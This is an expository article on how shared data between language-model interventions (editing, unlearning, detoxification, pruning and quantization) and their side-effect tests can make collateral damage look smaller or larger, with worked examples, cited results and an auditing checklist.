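# When Model Interventions and Their Side-Effect Tests Share the Same Data

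## What a side-effect claim says, and how data can be shared

Developers often want to change a language model after training it, for example to correct an outdated fact, remove a private person's details, or stop it from producing insults. Training a new model for each request would cost too much, so researchers have developed methods for altering the existing one, including model editing, unlearning and detoxification. An intervention is any deliberate change of this kind, and a side effect (or collateral damage) is an unintended change in the model's behaviour.

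Papers that introduce these methods usually report that the rest of the model was unharmed. Their evidence is a side-effect test, which measures some behaviour that should have stayed the same. This evidence is weaker than it looks when the test and the intervention use the same data. For example, *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) tested for damage on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that the paper calls "a neutral dataset excluded from unlearning", although the method's training text started from Wikitext sentences.

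### Editing, unlearning and detoxification

Model editing replaces one association in a model with another. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives the usual formal definition, in which an edit consists of an input, the output the model currently prefers, and the output the editor wants instead. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. (False facts make good tests because the new answer can only have come from the edit.) In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) sort the methods into four types. Some add new parameters and leave the old weights alone, some fine-tune the model (continue its training) under constraints, some train a second network to predict the right weight change, and some locate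 the parameters that hold the fact and rewrite them. All four are meant to be precise, so an edit about the Louvre should affect only what the model says about the Louvre. The GPT-2 edit affected more than that. After a mention of the museum, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, called the forget set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal result as the output distribution of a model retrained without that data, and unlearning as the search for an approximation to it. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training step on the forget set, so that the model gives that text less and less probability, but it does nothing to protect what the model should keep. In *MUSE*, an unlearning benchmark (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), plain gradient ascent on a set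 of BBC news articles reduced the model's score on questions about other articles, which it should still have been able to answer, from 55.2 to 0.0. Many methods therefore add a retain set, a sample of what the model should keep, and minimise a combined loss L = L_forget + λ L_retain, where λ sets the weight of the retain term. Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy and copyright law. A developer who honours a deletion request still needs a working model, so these papers also report "utility", the performance that should survive unlearning.

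Detoxification makes a model produce abusive text less often. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built 24,576 pairs of continuations, one toxic and one harmless for each prompt. They trained GPT-2 medium on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred continuation, here the harmless one, relative to the other. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. A model that produced only gibberish would also have a low toxicity score, so the drop means little without evidence that the model still writes normally.

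### What the tests measure

The claim is that *m*(*f′*, *D*) ≈ *m*(*f*, *D*) for every test set *D* unrelated to the target, where *f* is the original model, *f′* is the changed model and *m* is a measure. A test covers only one or a few such sets, so the reader has to infer that the claim holds for the rest, and shared data weaken that inference.

The side effects of unlearning can also be measured against a model retrained without the forget set, and the choice of baseline can change the result a good deal. In the Harry Potter half of MUSE, Lee and colleagues found a utility score of 66.9 for the original model, 74.5 for the retrained model and 64.7 after an unlearning method called task vectors. The score after unlearning is 13 per cent below the retrained model's and 3 per cent below the original's.

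**Perplexity** is the commonest measure for general language ability. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, a token being a word or piece of a word:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, and their average is 1.386. The perplexity is therefore 4, as if the model were choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. If an intervention halves the last probability, perplexity rises to about 5.04. If it also doubles the middle one, perplexity returns to 4, even though two of the three predictions have changed, because the improvement on the middle token offsets the damage to the last.

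Papers use "perplexity" for more than one quantity. In the detoxification work above, it measures how well the changed model predicts existing text. *UniDetox* (2025) reports the perplexity of the changed model's own output under a different model, LLaMA2-7B, which is closer to a fluency score. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports log perplexity, which is the average loss before taking the exponential.

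**KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two probability distributions directly. With *P* for the original model's next-token distribution and *P\** for the changed model's, over a vocabulary *W*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P^*) = \sum_{w \in W} P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree exactly. If a vocabulary has three words with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention swaps the last two probabilities, the divergence is about 0.04. Perplexity on a text that continues with the first word would not change. KL is thus the more sensitive measure, but someone still has to choose the contexts in which to compute it. KL is also used as a training penalty, and Ren and colleagues list KL on the retain set as one of the two standard retaining losses. When a model has been trained with this penalty, a low KL on the same contexts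 afterwards mostly confirms that the optimiser worked.

In model editing, the measure of side effects is **locality**, also called specificity. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of outputs on unrelated prompts that match the model's outputs before the edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the editing method ROME and CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts for trial edits. It tests prompts about nearby subjects instead. If the edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, a test prompt might be "The native language of Montesquieu is". The neighbourhood score is the share of such prompts on which the edited model still assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the newly inserted one.

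This test is narrow. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues reran it on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, with the edited statement placed before each prompt, and ROME's score fell from 0.79 to 0.33. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, so the longer prompt explains only part of ROME's drop. Locality is still not a solved problem. In *KLOD* (2026), whose method emphasizes preserving unrelated answers, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 99.89 for the success of 3,000 successive edits and 86.47 for locality on a question-answering dataset.

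**Benchmark accuracy** is the share of correct answers on a standard test such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. *SCAN* (2026) reports it under "general ability", separately from locality. An edit may damage the model's knowledge of nearby facts without affecting its school algebra, or the reverse. Accuracy is a coarse measure, because a right answer whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.4 still counts as right if it stays ahead of the alternatives. It also can hardly fall if the model was close to guessing before the edit.

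Two measures of word overlap are also common. F1, in Lee and colleagues' toxicity study, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of generated tokens that occur in the real continuation) and recall (the share of the real continuation's tokens that the model generates). ROUGE-L is similar but also depends on word order.

Unlearning papers tend to combine several measures of side effects into one score. The most common is **Model Utility**, from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 200 invented authors and twenty question-answer pairs about each. Researchers train a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. Model Utility uses three measures: the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE-L, and a Truth Ratio that compares the probability of wrong answers with that of a paraphrased correct one. Each is applied to questions about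 the remaining invented authors (the retain set), real authors, and world facts. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one very low result reduces it sharply. Eight results of 0.8 and one of 0.1 give 0.45, compared with 0.72 for an ordinary average. But three of the nine results come from the retain set. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still computes Model Utility this way.

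### Levels of sharing

Intervention data are all the data that shaped the changed model. They include examples of the target behaviour, any data used to choose settings, and the preservation data, which specify what the method should leave unchanged. In unlearning, the preservation data are called the retain set. A dataset's source corpus is the collection it was drawn or generated from. Source overlap exists when intervention data and a side-effect test come from the same source corpus, even if they share no items.

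The closeness varies. From strongest to weakest:

1. The same items. In TOFU, some methods train on question-answer pairs from the retain set, and Model Utility then scores answers to retain-set questions.
2. The same documents. TOFU's Truth Ratio uses new wordings of the answers, but about the same invented authors.
3. Different splits of one corpus. In the news half of MUSE, gradient ascent trains on some BBC articles and the utility test uses others from the same random division.
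4. Text generated from the corpus's prompts. In the GPT-2 toxicity study, sentences from WikiText-2 served as prompts for the training pairs, and perplexity on WikiText-2 served as the test.
5. The same genre. That study's F1 test used 2,000 Wikipedia sentences, which are encyclopaedic prose like WikiText-2 whichever articles they come from.

Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. Maini and colleagues limit computation by drawing one retain example for each forget example, over five passes. When 1 per cent of the authors are to be forgotten, this means 200 draws from 3,960 pairs, so the intervention uses at most about 5 per cent of the retain set. When 10 per cent are to be forgotten, it could use more than half. The rest of the retain set is a different split of the same corpus. Generated text can also move up the list if the prompts come from the passages used in the test.

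A retain set may also come from several sources. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) combines the remaining TOFU questions with text sampled from WikiText. Perplexity on WikiText would be a poor independent check on the resulting model. TOFU's world-facts questions would be a better check, since they belong to neither source.

Selection overlap is a separate kind of sharing that can occur without any training on the test data. It arises when researchers use a test to choose settings or checkpoints (saved stages of a training run) and then report results on that same test. Besides DPO, Lee and colleagues tried subtracting a "toxic" direction from GPT-2's internal activations, and they set the size of the subtraction so that perplexity would be close to the DPO model's. The three versions scored between 23.30 and 23.56, compared with 23.34 for DPO. They disclose how they chose the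 scale, but a reader who misses this could mistake the match for a finding. MUSE has a milder case. For six of its eight methods, MUSE stopped training at the first pass in which the retain-set score fell below the retrained model's, or after ten passes if it never did, and then reported that same score as utility.

### Two problems that resemble source overlap

Benchmark contamination means that test questions were already in the original model's training data. It raises the scores of both the original and the changed model, so a before-and-after comparison partly cancels it. Source overlap enters with the intervention and affects only the changed model, so it distorts the comparison itself. MUSE has source overlap without pretraining contamination. Its news articles date from after August 2023 and cannot have been in the pretraining data of its base model, LLaMA-2 7B, which was released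 earlier. But its forget, retain and holdout sets all come from one collection of BBC articles.

Source overlap can also be confused with shared content between the forget and retain sets, as when a news report to be deleted and a Wikipedia article to be kept describe the same earthquake. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark for this problem. Shared content raises the question of what the method should remove, whereas source overlap affects what the test can establish and can arise even if the two sets have no facts in common.

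### Where this sits among kinds of data leakage

Machine-learning researchers call the general fault data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between the predictors and the target that arises from data collection, sampling or pre-processing. Leakage usually inflates performance estimates because this relationship is absent from the population the claim is about. They found that it affected 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

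Their classification has eight types in three groups: no clean separation of training and test data, illegitimate features, and a test set from the wrong distribution. Five of the eight have fairly direct counterparts here.

| Kind of sharing | Nearest type of leakage |
|---|---|
| Same items | No test set; duplicates across training and test data |
| Same documents | Non-independence of training and test samples |
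| Different splits of one corpus | Sampling bias in the test data; non-independence if the splits hold related documents |
| Text generated from the corpus's prompts | Non-independence |
| Same genre | Sampling bias |
| Selection overlap | Feature selection on training and test data |

The last row fits least well because nobody is selecting features, but the mechanism is the same in that information from the test guides a choice made before the test. Joint pre-processing would apply if someone computed a statistic over a whole corpus before splitting it. Illegitimate features and temporal leakage have no obvious equivalent. Illegitimate features covers cases such as predicting high blood pressure from the drugs a patient takes for it, and temporal leakage concerns forecasts.

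The classification has to be adapted to fit side-effect tests. Kapoor and Narayanan study science that uses a model's performance as evidence, and they set aside research on new machine-learning methods. They worry about scores that are too high, whereas the concern with a side-effect test is a measured difference that is too small. Still, one of their qualifications applies directly. They do not count dependence between training and test samples as leakage when the claim itself is about data related in the same way. A random split of BBC articles is a good basis for a claim about BBC articles. Likewise, the statement that DPO raised GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 21.7 to 23.34 is sound wherever the training prompts came from. The overlap starts to matter when someone treats those numbers as evidence of the model's general language ability.

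## How shared data changes the measured damage

The rise in GPT-2's WikiText-2 perplexity from 21.7 to 23.34 is an increase in loss of 0.073 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, and adding *x* nats to the loss multiplies the perplexity by *e* to the power *x*.) How much of that figure applies to other text depends on what went into it. For a test corpus *C*, the change in average loss breaks down as follows:

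$$\Delta L(C) = \text{general damage} - \text{adaptation gain}(C) - \text{protection}(C)$$

General damage is the rise in loss on text unrelated to the intervention data. Adaptation gain is the improvement on *C* from tuning the model on similar text. Protection is the damage avoided on *C* because preservation data from the same source kept the model's behaviour there from changing.

Only general damage carries over to other text. Someone who uses the model to summarise contracts gets that damage without the two deductions, which apply only to *C* and text very similar to it. The equation is a rough accounting, because one test gives one number for three unknowns and real damage differs between kinds of text. But it does show that a test on *C* can stand in for a test of the whole model only if the two deductions are close to zero or someone has measured them.

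Suppose a model has a perplexity of 25 on both WikiText and a collection of forum posts. An intervention does 0.10 nats of damage per token everywhere, but because its training text came from Wikipedia, it also brings an adaptation gain of 0.08 nats on WikiText. The loss there rises by only 0.02 nats, so perplexity rises to 25.5 on WikiText and to 27.6 on the forum posts. A paper that tested only on WikiText would report a rise of 2 per cent, when the rise on the forum posts was more than 10 per cent. If the method also used Wikipedia text as preservation data, and this gave a further 0.03 nats of protection on WikiText, perplexity there would fall to 24.75 and the intervention would seem to have improved the model, although perplexity on the forum posts would still be 27.6.

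### Adaptation gain

A model trained on text from one source learns the source's vocabulary and writing habits as well as its content. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 on *New York Times* articles reduced its loss most at the beginnings of documents. The paper's tentative explanation is that an untuned model has to infer the kind of text from context, which is hardest in the opening lines, while a tuned model already predicts a newspaper article.

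Some of the gain may come from learning formatting rather than language. The standard test corpora contain leftovers of old processing, such as punctuation detached from its word and a placeholder for rare words. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues found that placeholder only 26 times in 40 billion bytes of training text. Undoing these artefacts before testing lowered perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, and they call this step "a simple form of domain adaptation". A model could improve its perplexity similarly by learning the formatting during an intervention, without getting better at English.

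GPT-2 has particular room to improve on Wikipedia text. Its makers collected its training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and recommended, a little over eight million documents in all. They removed every Wikipedia page because many test sets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap would have muddied their results. Some Wikipedia wording still got in through other sites, and 1.63 per cent of the eight-token sequences in WikiText-2's test set also occur in GPT-2's training text. But GPT-2 never trained on Wikipedia itself, so an intervention that uses Wikipedia sentences gives it new material. A model that had already trained on Wikipedia would have made much of this gain before the intervention. GPT-3 is one such model, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) leaves out the Wikipedia-based tests because GPT-3's training data contained all of them. Overlap may therefore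 have a larger effect in GPT-2 than in its successors.

Reid, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *M2D2*, divided Wikipedia into eleven broad areas, such as health or history, and continued training a small GPT-2 on one area at a time. Average perplexity on held-out articles from the same area fell from 26.5 to 20.7, a gain of about 0.25 nats. On the other ten areas, the tuned models averaged 23.3, so about half the gain carried over to subjects outside the tuning data. Testing on a different topic from the same source therefore does not remove the problem. They also found that a text's source often predicted a tuned model's performance on it better than its subject did.

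These gains are probably near the upper end of what an intervention could produce. The eleven areas contain between 52 and 379 million words each, far more than a typical edit or detoxification run uses. When Reid and colleagues tuned on narrower topics within each area, the average outside the topic was 26.1, hardly an improvement. They also write that GPT-2's original training data probably included Wikipedia, but the GPT-2 paper contradicts this. A model that had trained on Wikipedia might have gained less.

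### Protection

Preservation data can lower the measured damage without improving anything. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) has a typical arrangement. The experiment taught language models an invented verb, "blorked", from a small set of artificial sentences, and the worry was that this would erase other knowledge. So the training loss included a penalty:

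$$\text{Loss} = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_{s \in S}\sum_{t \in s} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(t)\,\|\,p_{\text{original}}(t)\big)$$

*L*<sub>CE</sub> is the ordinary next-token loss on the new sentences. *S* is a set of 100 other sentences, redrawn for every weight update from a pool that was two-thirds Wikipedia and one-third books. A weight change that makes the model worse at Python doesn't increase this penalty unless it also affects the model on the sampled sentences. Training therefore favours changes that rarely affect the model on encyclopaedia articles and books, and a later perplexity test on Wikipedia could miss the damage on other kinds of text.

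The geometry is easier to see in pruning, which shrinks a model by setting many of its weights to zero. Makni, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2026), in *Two for the Price of One*, set out the usual method. It runs a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and records the inputs *X* that reach each layer. It then looks for pruned weights that leave the layer's outputs on those inputs as close as possible to the originals. If Δ is the change in the weights, the quantity to minimise is

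$$\|X\Delta\|_F^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(\Delta^\top H \Delta) = \sum_i \lambda_i \,\|q_i^\top \Delta\|^2, \qquad H = X^\top X$$

The eigenvectors *q*<sub>*i*</sub> of *H* are directions in the layer's input space, and each eigenvalue λ<sub>*i*</sub> measures how large the layer's inputs from the calibration text are along that direction. A change along *q*<sub>*i*</sub> therefore does a lot of measured damage on that text when λ<sub>*i*</sub> is large and almost none when it is small.

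Suppose a layer has two directions, the calibration text's covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 100 and 1 along them, and the method must make a change of squared size 1. Splitting the change evenly would give an error of 50.5 on the calibration text, so the method puts it all in the second direction, where the error is 1. On another text that uses both directions equally, with eigenvalues of 50 and 50, the error is 50 wherever the change goes. The method's choice therefore avoids nearly all the damage on the calibration text but none on the other text. Some model editors limit their weight changes with the same kind of covariance matrix.

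Different kinds of English share many heavily used directions, so some of the protection extends to other corpora. This shared protection reduces the general damage, and the protection term in the equation covers only the protection specific to *C*.

### Choosing settings on the test

Selection overlap can also lower the measured damage, and the simplest cause is luck. If ten settings all do 0.10 nats of damage, and the test measures each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 0.02 nats, the lowest of the ten measurements will on average be about 0.07 nats.

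In *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, Williams and Aletras (2023) pruned LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, ten times by the same method, changing only which passages of web text served as calibration data. Accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ranged from 52.7 to 61.7 per cent. A researcher who kept the pruned model with the best RTE score and then reported that score would overstate how well the method usually performs, because the score would partly reflect a lucky choice of passages. RTE is a small test, and accuracy on most of the other tests varied less.

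A larger test would reduce the role of chance but would not remove the bias from adaptation to the test's source. Suppose general damage raises one checkpoint's loss by 0.10, but adaptation to WikiText lowers its loss there by 0.08, so its WikiText loss rises by only 0.02. For a second checkpoint, the damage is 0.05 and the gain is 0.01, so its WikiText loss rises by 0.04. Anyone who chooses the checkpoint with the lower WikiText perplexity will pick the first, which has twice the general damage, however precisely they measure perplexity. When the intervention and the test already share a source, using that test to choose a checkpoint tends to make the bias worse.

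### When overlap makes damage look larger

Adaptation gain can also be negative. In *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024) gave several models, including three sizes of GPT-2, one further pass of training on a single domain and then tested them on held-out text from that domain. Perplexity fell after training on scientific papers but tended to rise after training on Wikipedia. Reid and colleagues had found the opposite for Wikipedia using the same collection of texts. In some domains, the loss rose even on text the model had just trained on. Most of the deterioration came from a few tokens unrelated to any subject, chiefly line breaks.

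It is not clear why the two studies disagree. Reid and colleagues stopped training according to a validation score, which guards against this kind of decline, whereas Öncel and colleagues always trained for one full pass. The later study also plotted the 20 domains with the most extreme changes for each model, so although it is good evidence that a reversal can happen, it is poor evidence of how often one does.

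An intervention can produce a reversal more directly through its training targets. For example, it might take the opening words of Wikipedia sentences as prompts and train the model to continue them with clumsy machine-written text. The model learns to continue such openings in ways Wikipedia's writers would not, so its loss rises more on real articles than elsewhere. In detoxification work, one baseline trained with ordinary cross-entropy did end up with worse WikiText perplexity. With general damage of 0.10 and an adaptation gain of −0.05, WikiText perplexity in the earlier example would rise from 25 to 29.0, compared with 27.6 on the forum posts. Source overlap therefore makes the figure an unreliable measure of general damage, but does not imply that the true damage is larger.

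### Evidence from model compression

Research on compression shows the size of these effects fairly cleanly, because several groups have changed only the calibration text. Compression means pruning or quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Calibration text serves as the intervention data, and the people who choose it often test on the same source.

Williams and Aletras ran the largest of these comparisons, producing 1,800 compressed models from nine models, four compression methods and five sources of calibration text. Each calibration set had about 262,000 tokens. The clearest pattern came from SparseGPT, a pruning method that removes half the weights and adjusts the rest to compensate. The accuracy figures below are averages over ten tests of reading and common sense.

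| Model | WikiText perplexity, web-text calibration (C4) | WikiText perplexity, Wikipedia calibration | Accuracy, C4 (%) | Accuracy, Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 11.06 | 9.96 | 53.9 | 52.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 9.11 | 8.33 | 58.2 | 56.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | 7.21 | 6.75 | 63.7 | 61.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.39 | 11.28 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 14.25 | 14.46 | 52.9 | 51.2 |
| OPT-30B | 10.92 | 11.62 | 57.3 | 55.2 |

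Wikipedia calibration gave the best WikiText perplexity of the five sources in all six LLaMA and Vicuna models, but the worst accuracy in eight of the nine models tested. Choosing a source for the LLaMA and Vicuna models by WikiText perplexity alone would therefore usually have meant choosing the one that most harmed accuracy. For LLaMA-7B, whose perplexity before pruning was 5.68, the loss rose by 0.67 nats with web-text calibration and by 0.56 with Wikipedia. Calibrating on text similar to the test removed about 0.10 nats, or a sixth of the measured damage. The OPT models, an older family from Meta, showed no perplexity advantage from Wikipedia calibration.

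*GRASPrune* (2026) prunes LLaMA-2-7B using the same amount of data from either WikiText-2, the Penn Treebank (PTB, an old, heavily standardised corpus) or the web collection C4, and then tests every version on all three.

| Calibration text | WikiText-2 perplexity | PTB perplexity | C4 perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 6.47 | 48.18 | 11.44 | 0.614 |
| PTB | 7.74 | 14.93 | 11.81 | 0.586 |
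| C4 | 7.05 | 42.52 | 10.10 | 0.612 |

Each calibration source does best on its own test set. The advantage is between 0.09 and 0.18 nats on WikiText-2 and C4 but more than one nat on PTB, perhaps because PTB's formatting is unlike ordinary text. These advantages do not carry over to accuracy, where the model calibrated on PTB comes last. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) reports a similar result for a different pruning method. Three ways of adding PTB to its calibration data all reduced PTB perplexity, from 154 to as low as 114, but also lowered average accuracy, from 45.7 per cent to about 42 or 43.

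The advantage seems to depend on which dataset supplies the calibration text, rather than on which passages are used. *TWLA* (2026), a quantization method, also does better on whichever dataset, WikiText-2 or C4, supplied its calibration text. But varying the choice and number of WikiText-2 samples changed perplexity on held-out text by less than 1 per cent. Removing duplicate passages from the test would therefore have made little difference.

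Later work found much smaller effects in newer models, at least for quantization. Paglieri, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs*, compared OPT with Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and others, mostly at four bits per weight. Calibrating on random punctuation badly degraded OPT but barely affected the newer models. They then calibrated on the full test sets of two benchmarks, answers included, which is the closest possible form of sharing, and found no statistically significant improvement on those benchmarks.

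But the age of the model is only part of the explanation. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has an average accuracy of 67.8 per cent before compression. After four-bit quantization with a method called AWQ, the model scored 66.9 with C4 calibration and 67.1 with WikiText. After pruning with SparseGPT, it scored 54.8 with C4 and 52.6 with WikiText. The choice of text mattered again once the compression was severe enough to do real damage, although a second pruning method, Wanda, showed almost no difference. *WaterSIC* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B. When the model was quantized to two bits and then fine-tuned, each fine-tuning corpus gave the best result on its own test. At 3.5 bits or more, the differences shrank to within 0.15 points of perplexity.

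We would expect this of protection, because it cannot prevent more damage than the intervention would otherwise cause. If the intervention is gentle, there is little damage to mask. The results are misleading when the method has done considerable harm and the preservation data have kept that harm from appearing in the test. Adaptation gain is not limited in this way, since a model can improve on a corpus whether or not the intervention hurt it elsewhere.

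The analogy with compression has limits. Most of these methods match each layer's outputs and never train the model to predict the calibration text (WaterSIC's fine-tuning stage is an exception), so they provide evidence about protection and much less about adaptation. Compression also alters weights throughout the model and has no target behaviour, while an edit may rewrite a single layer to change a single fact. Subtracting the 0.10 nats found for a pruned LLaMA from an unlearning result would therefore be a mistake. Compression does show that a few hundred passages can be enough to make performance on one corpus differ from performance in general, and this finding applies to edits and unlearning too.

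Compression research also shows the risk of measuring general damage with a single number. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compares 15 calibration sources. Sources on which the model had higher perplexity tended to preserve general ability better but mathematics and programming worse. An average over general benchmarks cannot reveal this tradeoff, even if none of the benchmarks shares a source with the calibration data.

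### When testing on the same source is right

A good defence of testing on the source that supplied the intervention data is that machine learning normally works this way. Radford and colleagues describe the dominant approach as collecting examples of the desired behaviour, training a system to imitate them and testing it on held-out examples from the same distribution. This practice is still used in compression. *QAM-W* (2026) takes its calibration text from the training split of WikiText-2 and measures perplexity on the test split, though it also tests on other tasks.

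Adaptation gain and protection are real effects. The model predicts Wikipedia better than it would have without them, and anyone who gives it Wikipedia text benefits. If a publisher uses the model from the worked example only to complete encyclopaedia entries, it will see a harm of 0.02 nats, and the harm on forum posts won't matter. Developers can exploit this deliberately. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that calibrating on program code instead of web text raised a pruned model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by 60 per cent. For a coding assistant, code is the right text for both calibration and testing.

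The defence succeeds when the people making the claim know what text the model will process and the test represents it. It succeeds in part when the test represents only some of that text. If 70 per cent of a model's work is on Wikipedia-like text and the rest is on text like the forum posts, the expected damage is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.044 nats. This calculation requires a measurement from outside the shared source and an honest estimate of the proportions. As in any held-out test, the test items must also not have been used by the method or to choose its settings.

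If every method in a comparison uses the same data, the bias might cancel, and the comparison might still rank the methods correctly even if it underestimates the damage from each. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* gives this some support, since its main comparisons between pruning techniques came out the same whichever calibration text it used. But the bias doesn't cancel when methods use the data differently. A KL penalty on Wikipedia helps preserve a model's performance on WikiText, and plain gradient ascent has no such protection, so testing on WikiText will overstate the advantage of the method with the penalty.

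Most claims of "no side effects" are about general-purpose models, whose users may ask for a poem, a tax calculation or a translation from Korean. Radford and colleagues suspected that training on single tasks and single domains was a major reason systems at the time generalised poorly, and they called for measuring performance across a wide range of tasks and domains.

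## Tracing where the intervention data and the tests came from

Before running any model, an auditor can usually find out whether a test shares a source with an intervention. The work is mostly reading. The auditor lists everything that shaped the changed model, traces each item to a corpus and a split (training, validation or test), does the same for each test, and compares the two lists. The first list needs the most care, because what a paper calls its training data is often only part of what shaped the model.

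### Where data enter an intervention

There are seven places to look.

1. Target examples, meaning the forget set, the edit requests or the toxic text. These can vary within one paper. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, tried to remove knowledge of biosecurity with four different forget sets: one that experts had compiled, two that a language model had written, and one filtered from large text collections. Each has its own history.
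2. Preservation data, such as a retain set or locality examples. Zhu and colleagues used WikiText here.
3. The prompts and generators behind synthetic data. *DESTEIN*, a detoxification method from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), adds a vector to a model's internal activations, computed from pairs of toxic and harmless passages. For GPT-2 large, they sampled 10,000 passages from the model without any prompt, kept the 500 most toxic and had GPT-4 rewrite them politely. For larger models, they first prompted with 1,000 toxic sentences from ParaDetox, an existing detoxification dataset.
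4. Averages and covariances computed from text. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) blocked the flow of information through a model by replacing some internal states with their mean over 10,000 tokens of WikiText-103. No training step touched that text, so a list of training data would omit it. The Wikipedia covariances in some model editors are easy to miss for the same reason.
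5. Helper models. Li and colleagues picked their 500 toxic samples with the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. Its training data were comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, according to Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*.
6. Stopping rules. If a run ends when the score on some text passes a threshold, that text has helped to shape the model, as in MUSE's use of the retain-set score.
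7. The choice of settings, such as the layer to edit or the strength of a penalty. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried ROME on three weight matrices in each layer and scored every attempt on the first 2,000 CounterFact records. That is fine as a study of where editing works. But anyone who took the best layer from the sweep and then reported its specificity on the same records would have selection overlap.

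Settings can also come from a corpus that the final test does not use. In *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) chose their hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) in experiments on the Penn Treebank and kept them for WikiText-2.

For each entry, the auditor should record the corpus, its version, the split, the individual documents if they have identifiers, and how the data was used. Some entries will have to be marked "unknown". It is safer to count those as possible overlap than to leave them out, since readers can't distinguish a missing entry from an independent one.

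### Where common tests come from

The tests need tracing too, because you often can't tell their origins from their names. Merity and colleagues made WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 from Wikipedia articles. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) introduced zsRE in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* to test whether a system could find facts in a sentence by answering questions such as where someone was born. Researchers now use it as a source of facts to edit. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2018) traces zsRE's material through another dataset, WikiReading, to Wikidata, the fact database that accompanies Wikipedia. *Natural Questions* pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia pages.

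RealToxicityPrompts consists of the first halves of sentences from the web, which a model has to continue. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmarking project, treats the whole dataset as test data. MMLU's questions come from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reduced MMLU to 100 questions, now known as tinyMMLU, to save computing time.

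| Test | Origin of the material | Splits | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia articles rated Good or Featured | 600 training, 60 validation and 60 test articles | Merity and colleagues |
| WikiText-103 | The same | 28,475 training articles; the same 60 and 60 as WikiText-2 | Merity and colleagues |
| zsRE | Wikidata facts, Wikipedia sentences, crowdsourced questions | One version splits by relation, so the test relations are new | Levy and colleagues; *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* |
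| Natural Questions | Google queries and Wikipedia pages | 307,373 training, 7,830 development and 7,842 test examples | *Natural Questions* |
| CounterFact | Wikidata and ParaRel, a set of paraphrased fact prompts | 21,919 records, each with an edit and its own test prompts | Sen Sharma and colleagues |
| RealToxicityPrompts | OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training corpus | About 100,000 prompts, all for testing | Gehman and colleagues; *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* |
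| MMLU | Practice exams and other free online sources | 5 development questions per subject, 1,540 validation and 14,079 test | *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* |
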